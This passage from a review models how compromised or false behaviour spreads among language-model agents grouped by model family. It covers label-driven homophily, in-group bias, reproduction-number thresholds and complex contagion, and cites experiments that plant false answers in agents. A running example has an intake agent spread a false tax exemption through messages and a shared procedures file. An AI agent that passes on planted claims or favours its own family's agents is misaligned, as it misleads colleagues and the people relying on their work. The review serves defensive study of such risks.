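Agents with false labels grouped themselves mostly by those labels rather than by true family. In the groups with equal family sizes, their clusters matched the true families with a score of at most 0.13. Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also split the groups, so the splitting did not depend on the reputation of a brand like Qwen. Models could predict messages from their own family slightly better, regardless of label, but this difference was too small to explain the clusters.

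The runs without labels are the best evidence on lineage, because the agents could choose members of their own family but could identify them only by their writing. They hardly clustered, which is unsurprising because unaided models are often poor at recognising a family from its text. In a workplace that displays true model names, however, labels match lineage, so a preference for matching labels would produce homophily by lineage.

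The scores do not measure routing. A strong link requires both contact and agreement, so agents might have messaged agents with their own label more often, agreed with them more readily, or both. More frequent messaging would raise h, while readier agreement would raise the adoption probability, q, and these changes would affect an outbreak differently.

Visible labels also made groups perform worse on the cooperative tasks. Groups with labels succeeded 81 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for groups without them, and took about 30 per cent more rounds. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from the agents but keeping a record of them in the software that coordinates the agents. Hiding the names to improve performance would also remove the cue that produced the clusters.

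### How labels change the treatment of others

Labels affect how agents treat a partner as well as whom they choose. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated 500 turns of interaction among 20 agents, half labelled "Kappa" and half "Tilon". On each turn, one agent responded to another, for example by complimenting, criticising or cooperating with it, which raised or lowered the trust between them on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee repeated the simulation with models from six families.

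Agents treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden, but all six models favoured their own group when the labels were visible. Llama agents, for instance, paid compliments 11.9 percentage points more often to their own group. By turn 500, the gap in trust ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3, and it was still growing when the simulation ended. Mentioning the labels only twice per turn caused 34 to 80 per cent of the effect, depending on the model.

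Lee also computed the assortativity coefficient, r, for the network of agents that trusted each other. Random links would give r = (9/19 − 0.5)/0.5, or about −0.05, because each agent has nine possible partners with its own label and ten with the other. With hidden labels, the six models had coefficients between −0.070 and −0.048. Visible labels raised the coefficient for every model, to 0.093 for Qwen3, 0.083 for Falcon, and between −0.042 and −0.006 for the other four. The rise for those four was no more than 0.043.

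These simulations provide little evidence about lineage. All the agents in a run used the same model, so Kappas and Tilons were equally related, and the software picked partners at random. The simulations do suggest how homophily could build up where agents give work to those they trust, since small differences in treatment accumulate.

This build-up is not inevitable. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and found that a group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism. It then gave agents scripted histories of their group's behaviour. The favouritism vanished if the group had treated everyone equally, and reversed if the group had favoured outsiders. An individual's reputation could also override the label, at least in models able to keep track of it. Agents that join a fleet whose teams already mix model families may therefore keep mixing.

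### Similarity in persona or opinion

Other experiments have tested agents for homophily on traits unrelated to the underlying model, and only some have found it. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, gave an agent a task and six candidate partners with different personalities, such as open, conscientious or extraverted. All of them ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prompt described them as equally capable.

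Agents with an assigned personality chose a partner like themselves in 25 of 225 trials, or 11.1 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance (h of about −0.07). They mostly chose by task, picking open partners for creative work and conscientious ones for planning. They also seemed to look for traits they lacked. Agents without a personality chose the conscientious partner 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent for conscientious agents.

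Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, found the opposite. They had four models grow social networks of 1,500 members. Each new member had an attribute such as a religion or an age group, saw a random selection of existing members, and chose a few of them to connect with. Members tended to connect with others who shared their attribute, most strongly for politics and religion. The two studies may differ because Wang and colleagues asked for a colleague to help with a job, while Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked the model to imagine joining a social network, where people tend to seek out others like themselves.

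*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a live social network for language-model agents, and found that they were 1.91 times more likely to follow others whose posts already resembled their own. Connected agents also grew more alike over the following year, so a snapshot of the network would overstate how much similarity influenced whom they chose to follow. The study measured similarity by what agents wrote, which can differ widely between two agents on the same model.

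The work a company's agents do is more like the task in Wang and colleagues' experiment than like activity on a social network. An agent that looks for complementary skills might even favour another family if it rates that family as better at the job.

### Popularity, habit and routing rules

Agents that can see model names may choose the strongest model, whatever its family. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let networks of agents grow over 100 steps. An agent wrote a pitch to a potential partner, which saw the sender's model name and decided how much communication to accept. In networks that mixed GPT with Llama, Gemini with Qwen, or Grok with Mistral, the proprietary model generally became more influential, as did the larger model when both came from the same family.

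This resembles the row of the contact table in which both families favour A. Part of the concentration came from the software, which put agents from already prominent groups forward more often. Agents instructed to explain also gained more influence than agents instructed to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

Agents can also stay with a partner out of habit. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent could delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other, over 50 rounds. Agents typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds, frequently the worse one, and stayed with it. If a product's default first pairs an agent with a model from its own family, this habit could preserve the pairing even if the agent has no preference for its family.

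In many systems, agents do not choose which models they work with. Some of the selection methods that Cao and colleagues compared ranked candidates by measured ability, and others looked for models that behave differently from one another. The only obvious place for a family preference to enter is in methods where a language model chooses the team by reading descriptions of the candidates or interviewing them. Methods based on ability were among the best performers, and good selection beat random teams and simple rules of thumb by up to 36.1 per cent. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to overrule an agent that favours its own family.

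### The missing measurement

None of these experiments gives a Coleman index or an assortativity coefficient for contact by lineage, and no such figure appears to have been published for agents in real companies. Some of the data may already exist. Del Giudice and colleagues recorded enough to calculate h for their games, namely whom each agent messaged and which model it ran on. Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimated the average strength of links within and between types of agent in their model, but reported only the overall influence of each type.

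To distinguish deployed agents' own preferences from the effect of buying from one supplier, an analyst would need a record of exact model versions, which agent contacted which, which others were available at the time, and whether a person, a default setting or the agent made the choice. The evidence so far suggests that the supplier and the surrounding software matter more than any such preference, and that agents have little tendency to sort by lineage when they cannot see each other's family names. Until someone publishes such a record, any value of h in a model of an outbreak is an assumption.

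## When like-with-like contact lets an outbreak start

An assumed value of h is still useful because its effect depends on how the adoption probability, q, varies between pairs of families, which experiments can measure. If q is the same for every pair, homophily does not affect whether an outbreak can start. If agents adopt compromised behaviour more readily from their own family than from others, or if one family adopts it more readily than the rest, homophily can raise the reproduction number, R, from below 1 to above 1.

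### Counting cases by family

When groups differ in susceptibility, a single count of new cases per compromised agent no longer yields R. As *Mathematical epidemiology* explains, each group's cases then need a separate count. Epidemiologists keep those counts in a next-generation matrix, K. It has a column for each family a compromised agent might belong to and a row for each family in which it might cause new cases. The entry K(b,a) is the average number of agents in family b that one compromised agent in family a goes on to compromise:

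K(b,a) = d × [h·1(a=b) + (1 − h)·p(b)] × q(a→b)

Here d is fan-out, and q(a→b) is the adoption probability when an agent in family a contacts one in family b. The square bracket is the share of a's contacts that go to b, where p(b) is family b's share of the population and 1(a=b) is 1 if the two families are the same and 0 otherwise. The formula treats each agent as reserving a fraction h of its contacts for its own family and picking the rest at random from the whole population. Some of the random contacts are also within the family, so the total within-family share is h + (1 − h)p(a), which is the Coleman index formula rearranged. For simplicity, h and d are the same for every family.

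Suppose family A has 80 per cent of the agents and family B has 20 per cent. Each compromised agent makes five contacts at random (d = 5, h = 0), and q is 0.4 within a family and 0.1 across families.

| New cases in | From one case in A | From one case in B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Family B | 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

One case in A leads to 1.7 new cases on average, and one case in B leads to 0.8. An outbreak that starts with one case in B is still expected to grow, because half of those 0.8 cases are in A, where the behaviour spreads more easily. The expected number of new cases per round is 0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.4, then 4.0. Before long each round is about 1.63 times the size of the last, and an outbreak that starts in A settles at the same ratio. This ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and *Complex responses to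 movement-based disease control* defines the reproduction number, R, as this eigenvalue when there are several types of case. If h rises to 0.5 in this example, R rises from 1.63 to 1.82.

Jackson and López-Pintado prove that where a behaviour starts does not affect whether it takes hold, provided it can reach every group from every other. That condition fails when h is exactly 1. An outbreak then stays in the family where it began, and the largest eigenvalue describes only the family in which the behaviour spreads best.

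Wu and colleagues write the matrix for different model families and give each family its own correction rate, so a family that recovers slowly has larger numbers in its column. They have not filled in the matrix because the contact and correction rates would have to come from experiments on a monitored cluster of agents.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports a matrix of influence between language-model agents. Its entries measure how far feedback from one agent shifted another agent's preference among reasoning strategies. For three agents running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, the largest eigenvalue was about 1.30. Liu acknowledges that this eigenvalue cannot be below 1, because every diagonal entry is 1. Without the diagonal it would be 0.30. Neither figure is an R, because the entries measure the size of a shift rather than the number of new cases.

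### Equal adoption probabilities

If q is the same for every pair of families, a compromised agent compromises d × q others on average. Homophily changes which families those agents belong to but not their number, so R = dq at every value of h. Similarly, in Jackson and López-Pintado's model, when all types are equally prone to adopt a behaviour, the pattern of contact between types does not affect whether the behaviour can spread from a small start.

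Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove a more general version. They give each compromised agent a fixed budget of exposure, b, which it divides equally among the agents it can send to. If every agent is equally susceptible and has at least one recipient, then R = qb on any network, however uneven or divided. This is because each column of the matrix of shares adds up to 1, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1, and R is that eigenvalue multiplied by qb. The budget b corresponds to d, so when q is uniform, no way of sorting agents changes R, even one that a single index such as h could not describe.

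The result changes if each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, τ, because every new link then adds contact. On a network where each agent has k neighbours, R = qτk. A company that adds links therefore raises R by the same amount whether the new links connect agents in the same family or in different families.

Niu and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations of 32 agents, counting a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became compromised. With fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6 to 19.6 per cent. With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 for every number of neighbours, but the share of runs with an outbreak still ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent. In a small population, the shape of the network can therefore affect the risk of a large outbreak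 even when R stays the same.

Removing links can also make agents less accurate, since neighbours can correct mistakes. In a simple benchmark by Niu and colleagues, each agent alone is right 65 per cent of the time, and it takes a majority vote with its neighbours. It needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time. If τ = 0.12 and q = 2/3, 16 neighbours give an R of 1.28, so no network of this kind can both reach 90 per cent accuracy and be safe from outbreaks. The benchmark assumes that agents make independent mistakes, but language models often choose the same wrong answer, so real agents would probably gain less from each extra neighbour.

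The same researchers also ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. In each of 36 fictional tasks, they planted a false answer in one agent and let it report that answer to its neighbours. Each agent had two neighbours in a ring, four in a denser network, or all five other agents in a complete network.

| Neighbours per agent | Agents misled in the first round | Share of neighbours misled | Share of other agents eventually misled |
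|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

The last column comes from 12 tasks that the researchers continued until the spread stopped. The first-round figures equal the number of neighbours times one third, as R = dq predicts when each link carries the same exposure.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the design fixed q in advance. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and every false report from a neighbour had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, Grok followed the more reliable source where there was one. The two agents with the weakest private sources accepted the false report, the one with an equally reliable source said it was unsure, and the other three rejected it. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not show how easily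 Grok would be misled in ordinary work. A high R can also mean little in a tiny group. On the complete network, the first round produced 1.667 new cases on average, but it had already reached every agent that could be misled.

### Relatives that mislead each other more easily

Homophily starts to matter when q is higher within families than across them. Suppose there are n families of equal size, with probability q_within for a contact inside a family and q_cross for a contact between families. With random partners, a share 1/n of contacts stays inside the family, so the average adoption probability is

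q̄ = q_within/n + (1 − 1/n) × q_cross

Homophily reserves a fraction h of contacts for relatives, where the probability is q_within, and leaves the rest at the average. All the families are in the same position, so one compromised agent causes the same total number of new cases whichever family it belongs to, and that total is R:

R = d[q̄ + h(q_within − q̄)]

With four families, d = 5, q_within = 0.4 and q_cross = 0.1, the average q̄ is 0.175. R is then 0.875 with random partners and rises linearly with h to 2 when families are completely separate. It passes 1 at h = 1/9, where agents have one third of their contacts within their own family, compared with one quarter under random mixing. A preference too weak to notice could therefore allow outbreaks to grow when they would otherwise always die out.

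Homophily also increases the expected size of an outbreak below the threshold. When the families are equal, the expected total is 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. With random partners, R is 0.875 and the expected total is 8 cases. At h = 0.1, R is 0.9875 and the expected total is 80.

Homophily raises R less when one family dominates the population, because most contact then stays inside that family anyway. In the earlier example, where family A has 80 per cent of the agents, the same two adoption probabilities give an R of 1.63 at h = 0 and 2 at h = 1. In a fleet that runs almost entirely on one developer's models, homophily raises R only slightly.

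If q_cross is larger than q_within, homophily lowers R. Agents might, for instance, defer to a stronger model from another family but double-check claims from models like themselves. With the two probabilities swapped, R falls from 1.625 with random partners to 0.5 with complete separation, passing 1 at h = 5/9. Only experiments can show which probability is larger.

### One family that is easier to mislead

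Some families may also be easier to mislead than others. Suppose q depends only on the recipient's family, so a cautious family rejects most false claims no matter who passes them on. If agents meet at random, R is d times the average q, weighted by family size. If agents meet only their own family, R is d times the highest q, because the most susceptible agents then meet only each other. Between these extremes, R never falls as h rises.

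A short matrix argument shows why. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the families' adoption probabilities, and let u be a vector with the entry √(p(b)q(b)) for each family b. Rescaling the rows and columns of K in a way that preserves its eigenvalues turns it into a symmetric matrix:

d × [hD + (1 − h)uuᵀ]

The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M is the highest value that xᵀMx takes over all vectors x of length 1. For any one x, this value follows a straight line as h changes. The highest of many straight lines forms a curve that can bend upwards but never downwards, so R can never fall if it does not fall at the start. At h = 0 the best x points in the same direction as u, and the slope there is

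d × (variance of q) / (mean of q)

with both quantities weighted by family size. A variance is never negative, so R rises from the start if families differ and stays flat if they don't. The same result holds if q depends only on the sender's family, perhaps because one model writes more convincing messages, since the matrix for that situation has the same eigenvalues.

Mixing between families protects the population here because many of a susceptible agent's contacts are with agents that will probably refuse. Homophily redirects those contacts to other susceptible agents. It also makes resistant agents meet each other more often, but this doesn't offset the added risk, because an outbreak needs only one family in which to grow.

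Jackson and López-Pintado worked out exactly how much homophily this takes when there are two types. They describe each type by its growth factor, x₁ or x₂, which is the reproduction number it would have in isolation. A share π of each type's contacts is with its own type. A behaviour spreads from a small start if x₁x₂ > 1. It also spreads if x₁x₂ ≤ 1 and π is greater than

π₀ = (1 − x₁x₂) / (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂)

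Suppose two equally large families have growth factors of 1.5 and 0.2, as they would with d = 5 and adoption probabilities of 0.3 and 0.04. Then π₀ = (1 − 0.3)/(1.7 − 0.6) = 0.7/1.1, or about 64 per cent. With random partners, each family has half its contacts with its own type, so R is 0.85 and the behaviour dies out. The behaviour can persist once each family has more than 64 per cent of its contacts with its own type (h above about 0.27).

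When the other condition, x₁x₂ > 1, holds, the families are so susceptible that no amount of mixing between them can prevent an outbreak. If agents contacted only the other family, the behaviour would alternate between families, and the number of cases would grow by a factor of x₁x₂ every two steps. With growth factors of 6 and 0.2, this product is 1.2, so the behaviour would still spread.

A growth factor depends on both the average number of contacts and how evenly they are distributed. When contacts run both ways, a well-connected agent is more likely to catch the behaviour and also passes it to more agents. Jackson and López-Pintado therefore divide the average of the squared number of contacts by the average number. If half of a family's agents have two contacts and half have eight, the average is five, but the behaviour spreads as if every agent had 6.8. A family that supplies the coordinating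 agents in many teams could have a high growth factor for this reason alone.

With more than two types, an outbreak can start if one type's growth factor times its share of own-type contacts exceeds 1. In the example, two thirds of the susceptible family's contacts would have to be within the family. This requirement is slightly stricter than 64 per cent because it ignores cases that return through the other family. However, an operator can check one family without knowing anything about the others. If a family meets the condition, the behaviour has what Jackson and López-Pintado call a toehold, from which it can spread to more resistant families too.

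They also show that if no type could sustain the behaviour in isolation, no mixture of types can. This result holds only when susceptibility depends on the recipient alone. In the four-family example with q_within at 0.1 and q_cross at 0.4, each family alone has an R of 0.5, but random mixing gives 1.625. Testing each family separately would therefore not reveal that the behaviour can spread in the mixed population.

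Epidemiologists have found the same effect in vaccination models. In *Population heterogeneity in vaccine coverage impacts epidemic thresholds and bifurcation dynamics*, the reproduction number of two unequally protected groups rises with contact inside the groups, because mixing lets the better-protected group hold back the outbreak. A lower threshold does not necessarily mean that more agents end up compromised, and Jackson and López-Pintado leave that question open. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and López-Pintado (2018) found in *Mixing and diffusion in a two-type population* that mixing two groups can have non-monotonic effects, and that some changes in mixing can benefit both groups.

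### Small groups and repeated contacts

All these results assume a very large population in which a compromised agent's contacts are nearly always still uncompromised. Wu and colleagues caution that a limited number of agents, repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and rules that block certain actions can all shift the threshold.

Homophily concentrates the same number of contacts on fewer agents, so more contacts are repeated. Suppose the four families in the earlier example have ten agents each and no contact with other families, so R should be 2. The first compromised agent contacts five of the nine other agents in its family and compromises two. When one of those two makes its own five contacts, two of the other nine are already compromised, so on average more than one contact is wasted. That agent can be expected to compromise at most about 1.6 others. In a family of 1,000, the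 loss would be negligible. The formulas are therefore more accurate for a large platform than for a dozen agents in an accounting firm, where they overstate the harm from homophily.

Loops, in which an agent's contacts also contact each other, have a similar effect. A planted claim keeps returning to agents that have already accepted or rejected it. This slows any behaviour that needs only one contact to spread, but it can help a behaviour that needs several.

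### Behaviour that needs several sources

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which can spread through contact with a single carrier, from complex contagions, which need contact with two or more. Colds and news of football scores are simple contagions, while joining a risky protest is often a complex one because people wait until several others have joined.

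A complex contagion depends on the number of sources rather than the number of exposures, so one source can repeat itself indefinitely without success. In a simple contagion, repeated exposure to the same source raises the chance of success. If each exposure independently succeeds with probability P, at least one of E exposures succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E. Five messages from the same agent, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, therefore have a 41 per cent chance overall.

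Centola and Macy give several reasons for needing more than one source, and credibility is the one most likely to apply to agents. A surprising claim seems less likely to be invented when different sources report it. But an agent may be bad at telling whether its sources are independent. In the accounting firm, the intake agent sent the false exemption to a colleague and also wrote it into the procedures file. An agent that saw both the message and the file could count them as two sources, even though both came from the intake agent.

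R becomes unreliable if agents adopt the behaviour only after exposure to several sources. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is compromised and every agent has five random contacts. About one agent in 200 then has a compromised contact, but only about one in 100,000 has two. If agents need two compromised contacts to adopt the behaviour, the behaviour dies out unless it starts with many agents at once or with a few that share contacts. Jackson and López-Pintado exclude this case by assuming that every type includes some agents that might adopt after meeting a single adopter. If every agent needs two, every entry in the next-generation matrix is zero and R can't show how large a start the behaviour needs.

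Homophily can help an outbreak start by concentrating the early cases. *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) simulated two equal communities totalling about 131,000 members, who had 20 contacts on average. Members adopted a behaviour once more than 40 per cent of their contacts had. The initial adopters were 17 per cent of the population, all in one community. When very few links crossed between communities, the behaviour filled the initial adopters' community but never took over the other. When nearly half the links crossed, the initial adopters were spread too thinly among everyone's contacts, and the behaviour failed even in their own community. It took over both communities only when the share of crossing links was between these levels.

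The fewest initial adopters were needed for a population-wide outbreak when about 22 per cent of links crossed between communities, an h of about 0.57. With simple contagion, more homophily never made it harder to start an outbreak unless q was higher across families. With complex contagion, more homophily helps an outbreak up to a point, then confines the behaviour to the community where it started. *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to many communities, with the initial adopters spread evenly among them. In the two-community simulation, the initial adopters made up a third of their own community, far more than one bad invoice would compromise. A widely read file or a flawed update could reach that many agents at once.

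Centola and Macy's results concern clusters, in which an individual's contacts also know each other. A single long tie carries news quickly to a distant part of the network, but a complex contagion needs more than one source, so it has to spread over wide bridges made of several ties. A large model family isn't necessarily a cluster in this sense, because two agents on the same model may have no contacts in common.

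### Which kind of contagion agents show

Language-model agents often respond to the number of peers who accept a claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told an agent that some of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and measured the probability that it would agree. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, this probability stayed low when few peers had accepted the forecast, then rose steeply as more did. When the forecast was plausible, the probability reached 50% with three expert peers, but it took more than nine unreliable peers to reach the same level. Agents with a credulous persona agreed after hearing that one peer had accepted the forecast, while those with a hardened persona never agreed.

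Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on networks with the same number of links. The belief reached 67 per cent of agents on average when the network was highly clustered and 43 per cent when it was close to random, as the theory of complex contagion predicts. The result held for a second model, Mistral-7B, and for forecasts of commuting time. However, the standard prompt described the agents as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, so the need for several sources came partly from the prompt. The researchers also ran the comparison on claims of borderline plausibility, where the network's shape is most likely to matter.

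*Bias Cascade* (2026) found that clustering reduced adoption of a behaviour in three of five runs, increased it in one and made no difference in one. Two initial adopters tried to spread the behaviour among 14 other agents, each with four contacts. In one run that the paper describes in detail, half of the agents that heard about the behaviour adopted it on both networks, but all 14 heard about it on the random network and only eight on the clustered one. Agents at the edge of the cluster rejected the behaviour, which cut off the agents beyond them. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that clusters can also contain an outbreak.

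Randomness in agents' decisions may help to explain such results. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) revisits Centola and Macy's argument and finds that long ties speed up the spread if individuals sometimes adopt a behaviour from fewer sources than they normally need. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent that normally needs two confirmations may occasionally act on one. Even a few such lapses can carry the behaviour to a distant group, where it can then gain enough adopters to keep spreading.

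The same model can also show either kind of contagion, depending on the message. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on Mistral-7B whether they would share a political post, given how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. When one of three accounts had shared the post, agents shared one supporting gun rights 82 per cent of the time, but each of three others at most 23 per cent of the time. On a sparse network of 1,000 agents, the gun-rights post spread from under 2 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent. The other posts spread only in proportion to the number of agents that shared them at the start.

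The number of contacts mattered too. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. A threshold measured in a small team may therefore be wrong for a large platform. These agents had been told to maximise engagement, and sharing a post is a much smaller step than paying a false invoice.

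Behaviour that has to displace an established habit also needs a critical mass. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on a word, then added a minority that always used a different one. The agents followed decision rules that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. On the network with the most uneven distribution of contacts, the critical mass was typically 16 per cent of the population when the minority was placed at random, but only 3 per cent when it held the best-connected positions. For this kind of change, a model family's positions in the network may matter more than its preference for its own members.

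*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) varied homophily directly, though by opinion rather than by model. Neighbouring agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Low homophily helped the population converge, while high homophily could preserve separate camps. The two models tested also behaved differently on comparable networks. Because both camps held their opinions from the start, the experiment can show whether a view spreads between groups, but not whether a rare view can take hold.

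An operator could find out which theory applies by planting a harmless false claim and recording how often agents act on it after hearing it from one, two or three sources. The operator would record this separately for sources in the agent's own family and in other families. If agents often act on a single source, the operator can use the results to fill in the next-generation matrix. If they almost never do, the operator needs to know how many agents one planted file or message could compromise at once.

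## Faster growth, later crossing and final reach

When a single contact can spread a behaviour and R is above 1, homophily can make an outbreak grow faster, reach a second family later and compromise more agents in the end, all in the same population. Suppose four families have 1,000 agents each and a compromised agent makes ten contacts before someone corrects it (d = 10). Each contact succeeds with probability 0.4 within a family and 0.1 across families. The formula for equal families then gives R = 1.75 with random partners, 3.775 at h = 0.9 and 4 at h = 1. If each compromised agent makes its ten contacts in one round, early cases double about every 1.2 rounds with random partners and about every half round at h = 0.9.

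### The first crossing

With random partners, three quarters of an agent's contacts are in other families, so each case causes an average of 10 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.75 cases outside its own family. At h = 0.9, only 7.5 per cent of contacts are in other families, and the average falls to 0.075. Infection therefore crosses between families about once every 1.3 cases with random partners, and about once every 13 cases at h = 0.9.

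Thirteen cases accumulate quickly when each one causes 3.7 others in its own family. The table gives the expected number of new cases outside the family where the outbreak began.

| Adoption probabilities | h | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 within, 0.1 across | 0 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 within, 0.1 across | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.175 for every pair | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
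| 0.175 for every pair | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

In the first two rows, homophily protects the other families for three rounds. By the fourth round, they have more than twice as many new cases as they would with random partners, because the outbreak has grown so large in the family where it began. A bank whose payment agents belong to a second family would benefit from the delay only if its staff noticed the problem in time.

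The last two rows use the same q for every pair, so R is 1.75 whatever the value of h, and homophily only delays the spread to other families. The number of new cases outside the first family in round n is 1 − hⁿ times the number with random partners. For h = 0.9, this factor is 34 per cent in round 4 and 65 per cent in round 10.

Most epidemiological work on divided populations gives every contact the same chance of transmission, as in these last two rows. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues review studies that disagree about whether communities help or hinder an epidemic, but those that kept each individual's number of contacts the same found that communities hinder it. When nobody recovers, communities confine the infection around its starting point, and fewer people have it at any given time. In SIR models, stronger communities also reduce the total number of people ever infected.

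*Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) simulated outbreaks on 580 real social networks from 65 animal species and measured how long a simple contagion took to reach three quarters of each network. Strong divisions slowed it only in networks with many communities. The network measures and type of contagion together explained just 14 per cent of the variation in times. A contagion in which animals copied what most of their contacts did spread faster in the most divided networks, probably because members of a small group reinforce each other.

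Even with equal transmission, community structure can affect two measures of spread in opposite ways. In *Epidemic spreading in modular time-varying networks* (2017), which models contacts that change over time, stronger communities lowered the epidemic threshold, while links between communities sped up the spread.

### Contagion and averaging

Golub and Jackson obtained their contrasting results on random networks in which the chance of a link between two agents depends on their types. The journal version, *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (2011), compares averaging neighbours' opinions with direct contagion, in which an agent adopts a behaviour as soon as one neighbour has it.

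The speed of direct contagion depends on the number of steps between agents. If every agent has d neighbours, an agent can reach about dᵏ others in k steps, so it can reach a population of n in about log n / log d steps. For 4,000 agents with ten neighbours each, that is about 3.6 steps. Homophily changes which agents are close to each other, but the number within reach still multiplies by about ten at each step, so the average distance hardly changes unless h is close to 1.

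In networks that are large and dense enough, averaging reaches consensus in about log n / log(1/h) rounds, to within a factor of two. For 4,000 agents this gives 12 rounds at h = 0.5 and 79 at h = 0.9. Adding links doesn't speed up consensus if homophily stays the same. An agent with nine links inside its own group and one outside gets 10 per cent of its influence from outside, and so does an agent with eighteen and two.

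Slow averaging can also lead a group to the wrong answer for a while. Golub and Jackson consider a vote in which, for example, 55 per cent of all agents start with correct evidence, but only 40 per cent of those in the majority group do. If the majority group makes up 60 per cent of the population and h is 0.9, the vote gives the right answer before any discussion but the wrong one after one to ten rounds. This is because agents in the majority group mostly average with one another, and most of them started with incorrect evidence. At h = 0.5, the vote is right again by the second round.

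Compromised behaviour spreads more like direct contagion than like averaging. The intake agent at the accounting firm either applies the false exemption or doesn't, and one message may be enough to make it do so. Averaging better describes agents that pool forecasts or confidence ratings.

However, Golub and Jackson's result for direct contagion assumes that every link is equally likely to transmit, since they model unreliable transmission by deleting each link with the same probability. If agents from the same family mislead each other more easily, homophily increases the number of links that transmit. In the example, the average number of successful contacts per agent rises from 1.75 with random partners to 3.775 at h = 0.9. By the same rough arithmetic, the behaviour then reaches 4,000 agents in about six steps instead of about 15.

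The averaging result is still useful for crossing times. Under averaging, the difference in opinion between two groups shrinks to h times its previous size each round. When q is the same for every pair, the other families' shortfall in cases, as a proportion of the cases expected under random mixing, shrinks at the same rate. Homophily can therefore keep an outbreak unevenly distributed for a long time without changing its total growth.

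### How many agents the outbreak reaches

The SIR final-size equation for a uniform population extends to several families. If the families are equally large and the outbreak eventually compromises a share z(a) of each family a, an agent in family b faces, on average, as many successful attempts as the sum of K(b,a) × z(a) over all families. It escapes with probability e raised to minus that sum. In the example all four families are in the same position and each row of K adds up to R, so the equation keeps its simple form:

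z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

*Optimal vaccination at high reproductive numbers* (2022) derives the final size of an outbreak across several unequal groups by adding up each group's exposure over the whole outbreak. The result doesn't depend on when cases occur, so a delay in crossing between groups doesn't by itself reduce the final size.

Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2023) prove in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* that when R is above 1 and infection can pass from any group to any other, directly or indirectly, the equations have exactly one nonzero solution. This rules out a second solution in which a large outbreak stays in one family. Such solutions exist at h = 1, where infection cannot pass between families.

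| h | R | Chance that one case starts a large outbreak | Agents compromised at some point (SIR) | Agents compromised at any one time (SIS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 76% | 71% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 3.775 | 99% | 97.5% | 74% |
| 1 | 4 | 99% | 24.5% | 19% |

The last two columns describe outbreaks that take off. The calculation of the chance of taking off assumes that each agent has exactly ten contacts and that each contact succeeds independently. Homophily makes outbreaks much less likely to die out early by chance here, because the first agent usually misleads several relatives at once.

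Going from random partners to h = 0.9 adds about a quarter of the population to the final size. Raising h further to 1 removes almost three quarters of it, because an outbreak that compromises 98 per cent of one family can no longer spread to other families.

### How complete the separation must be

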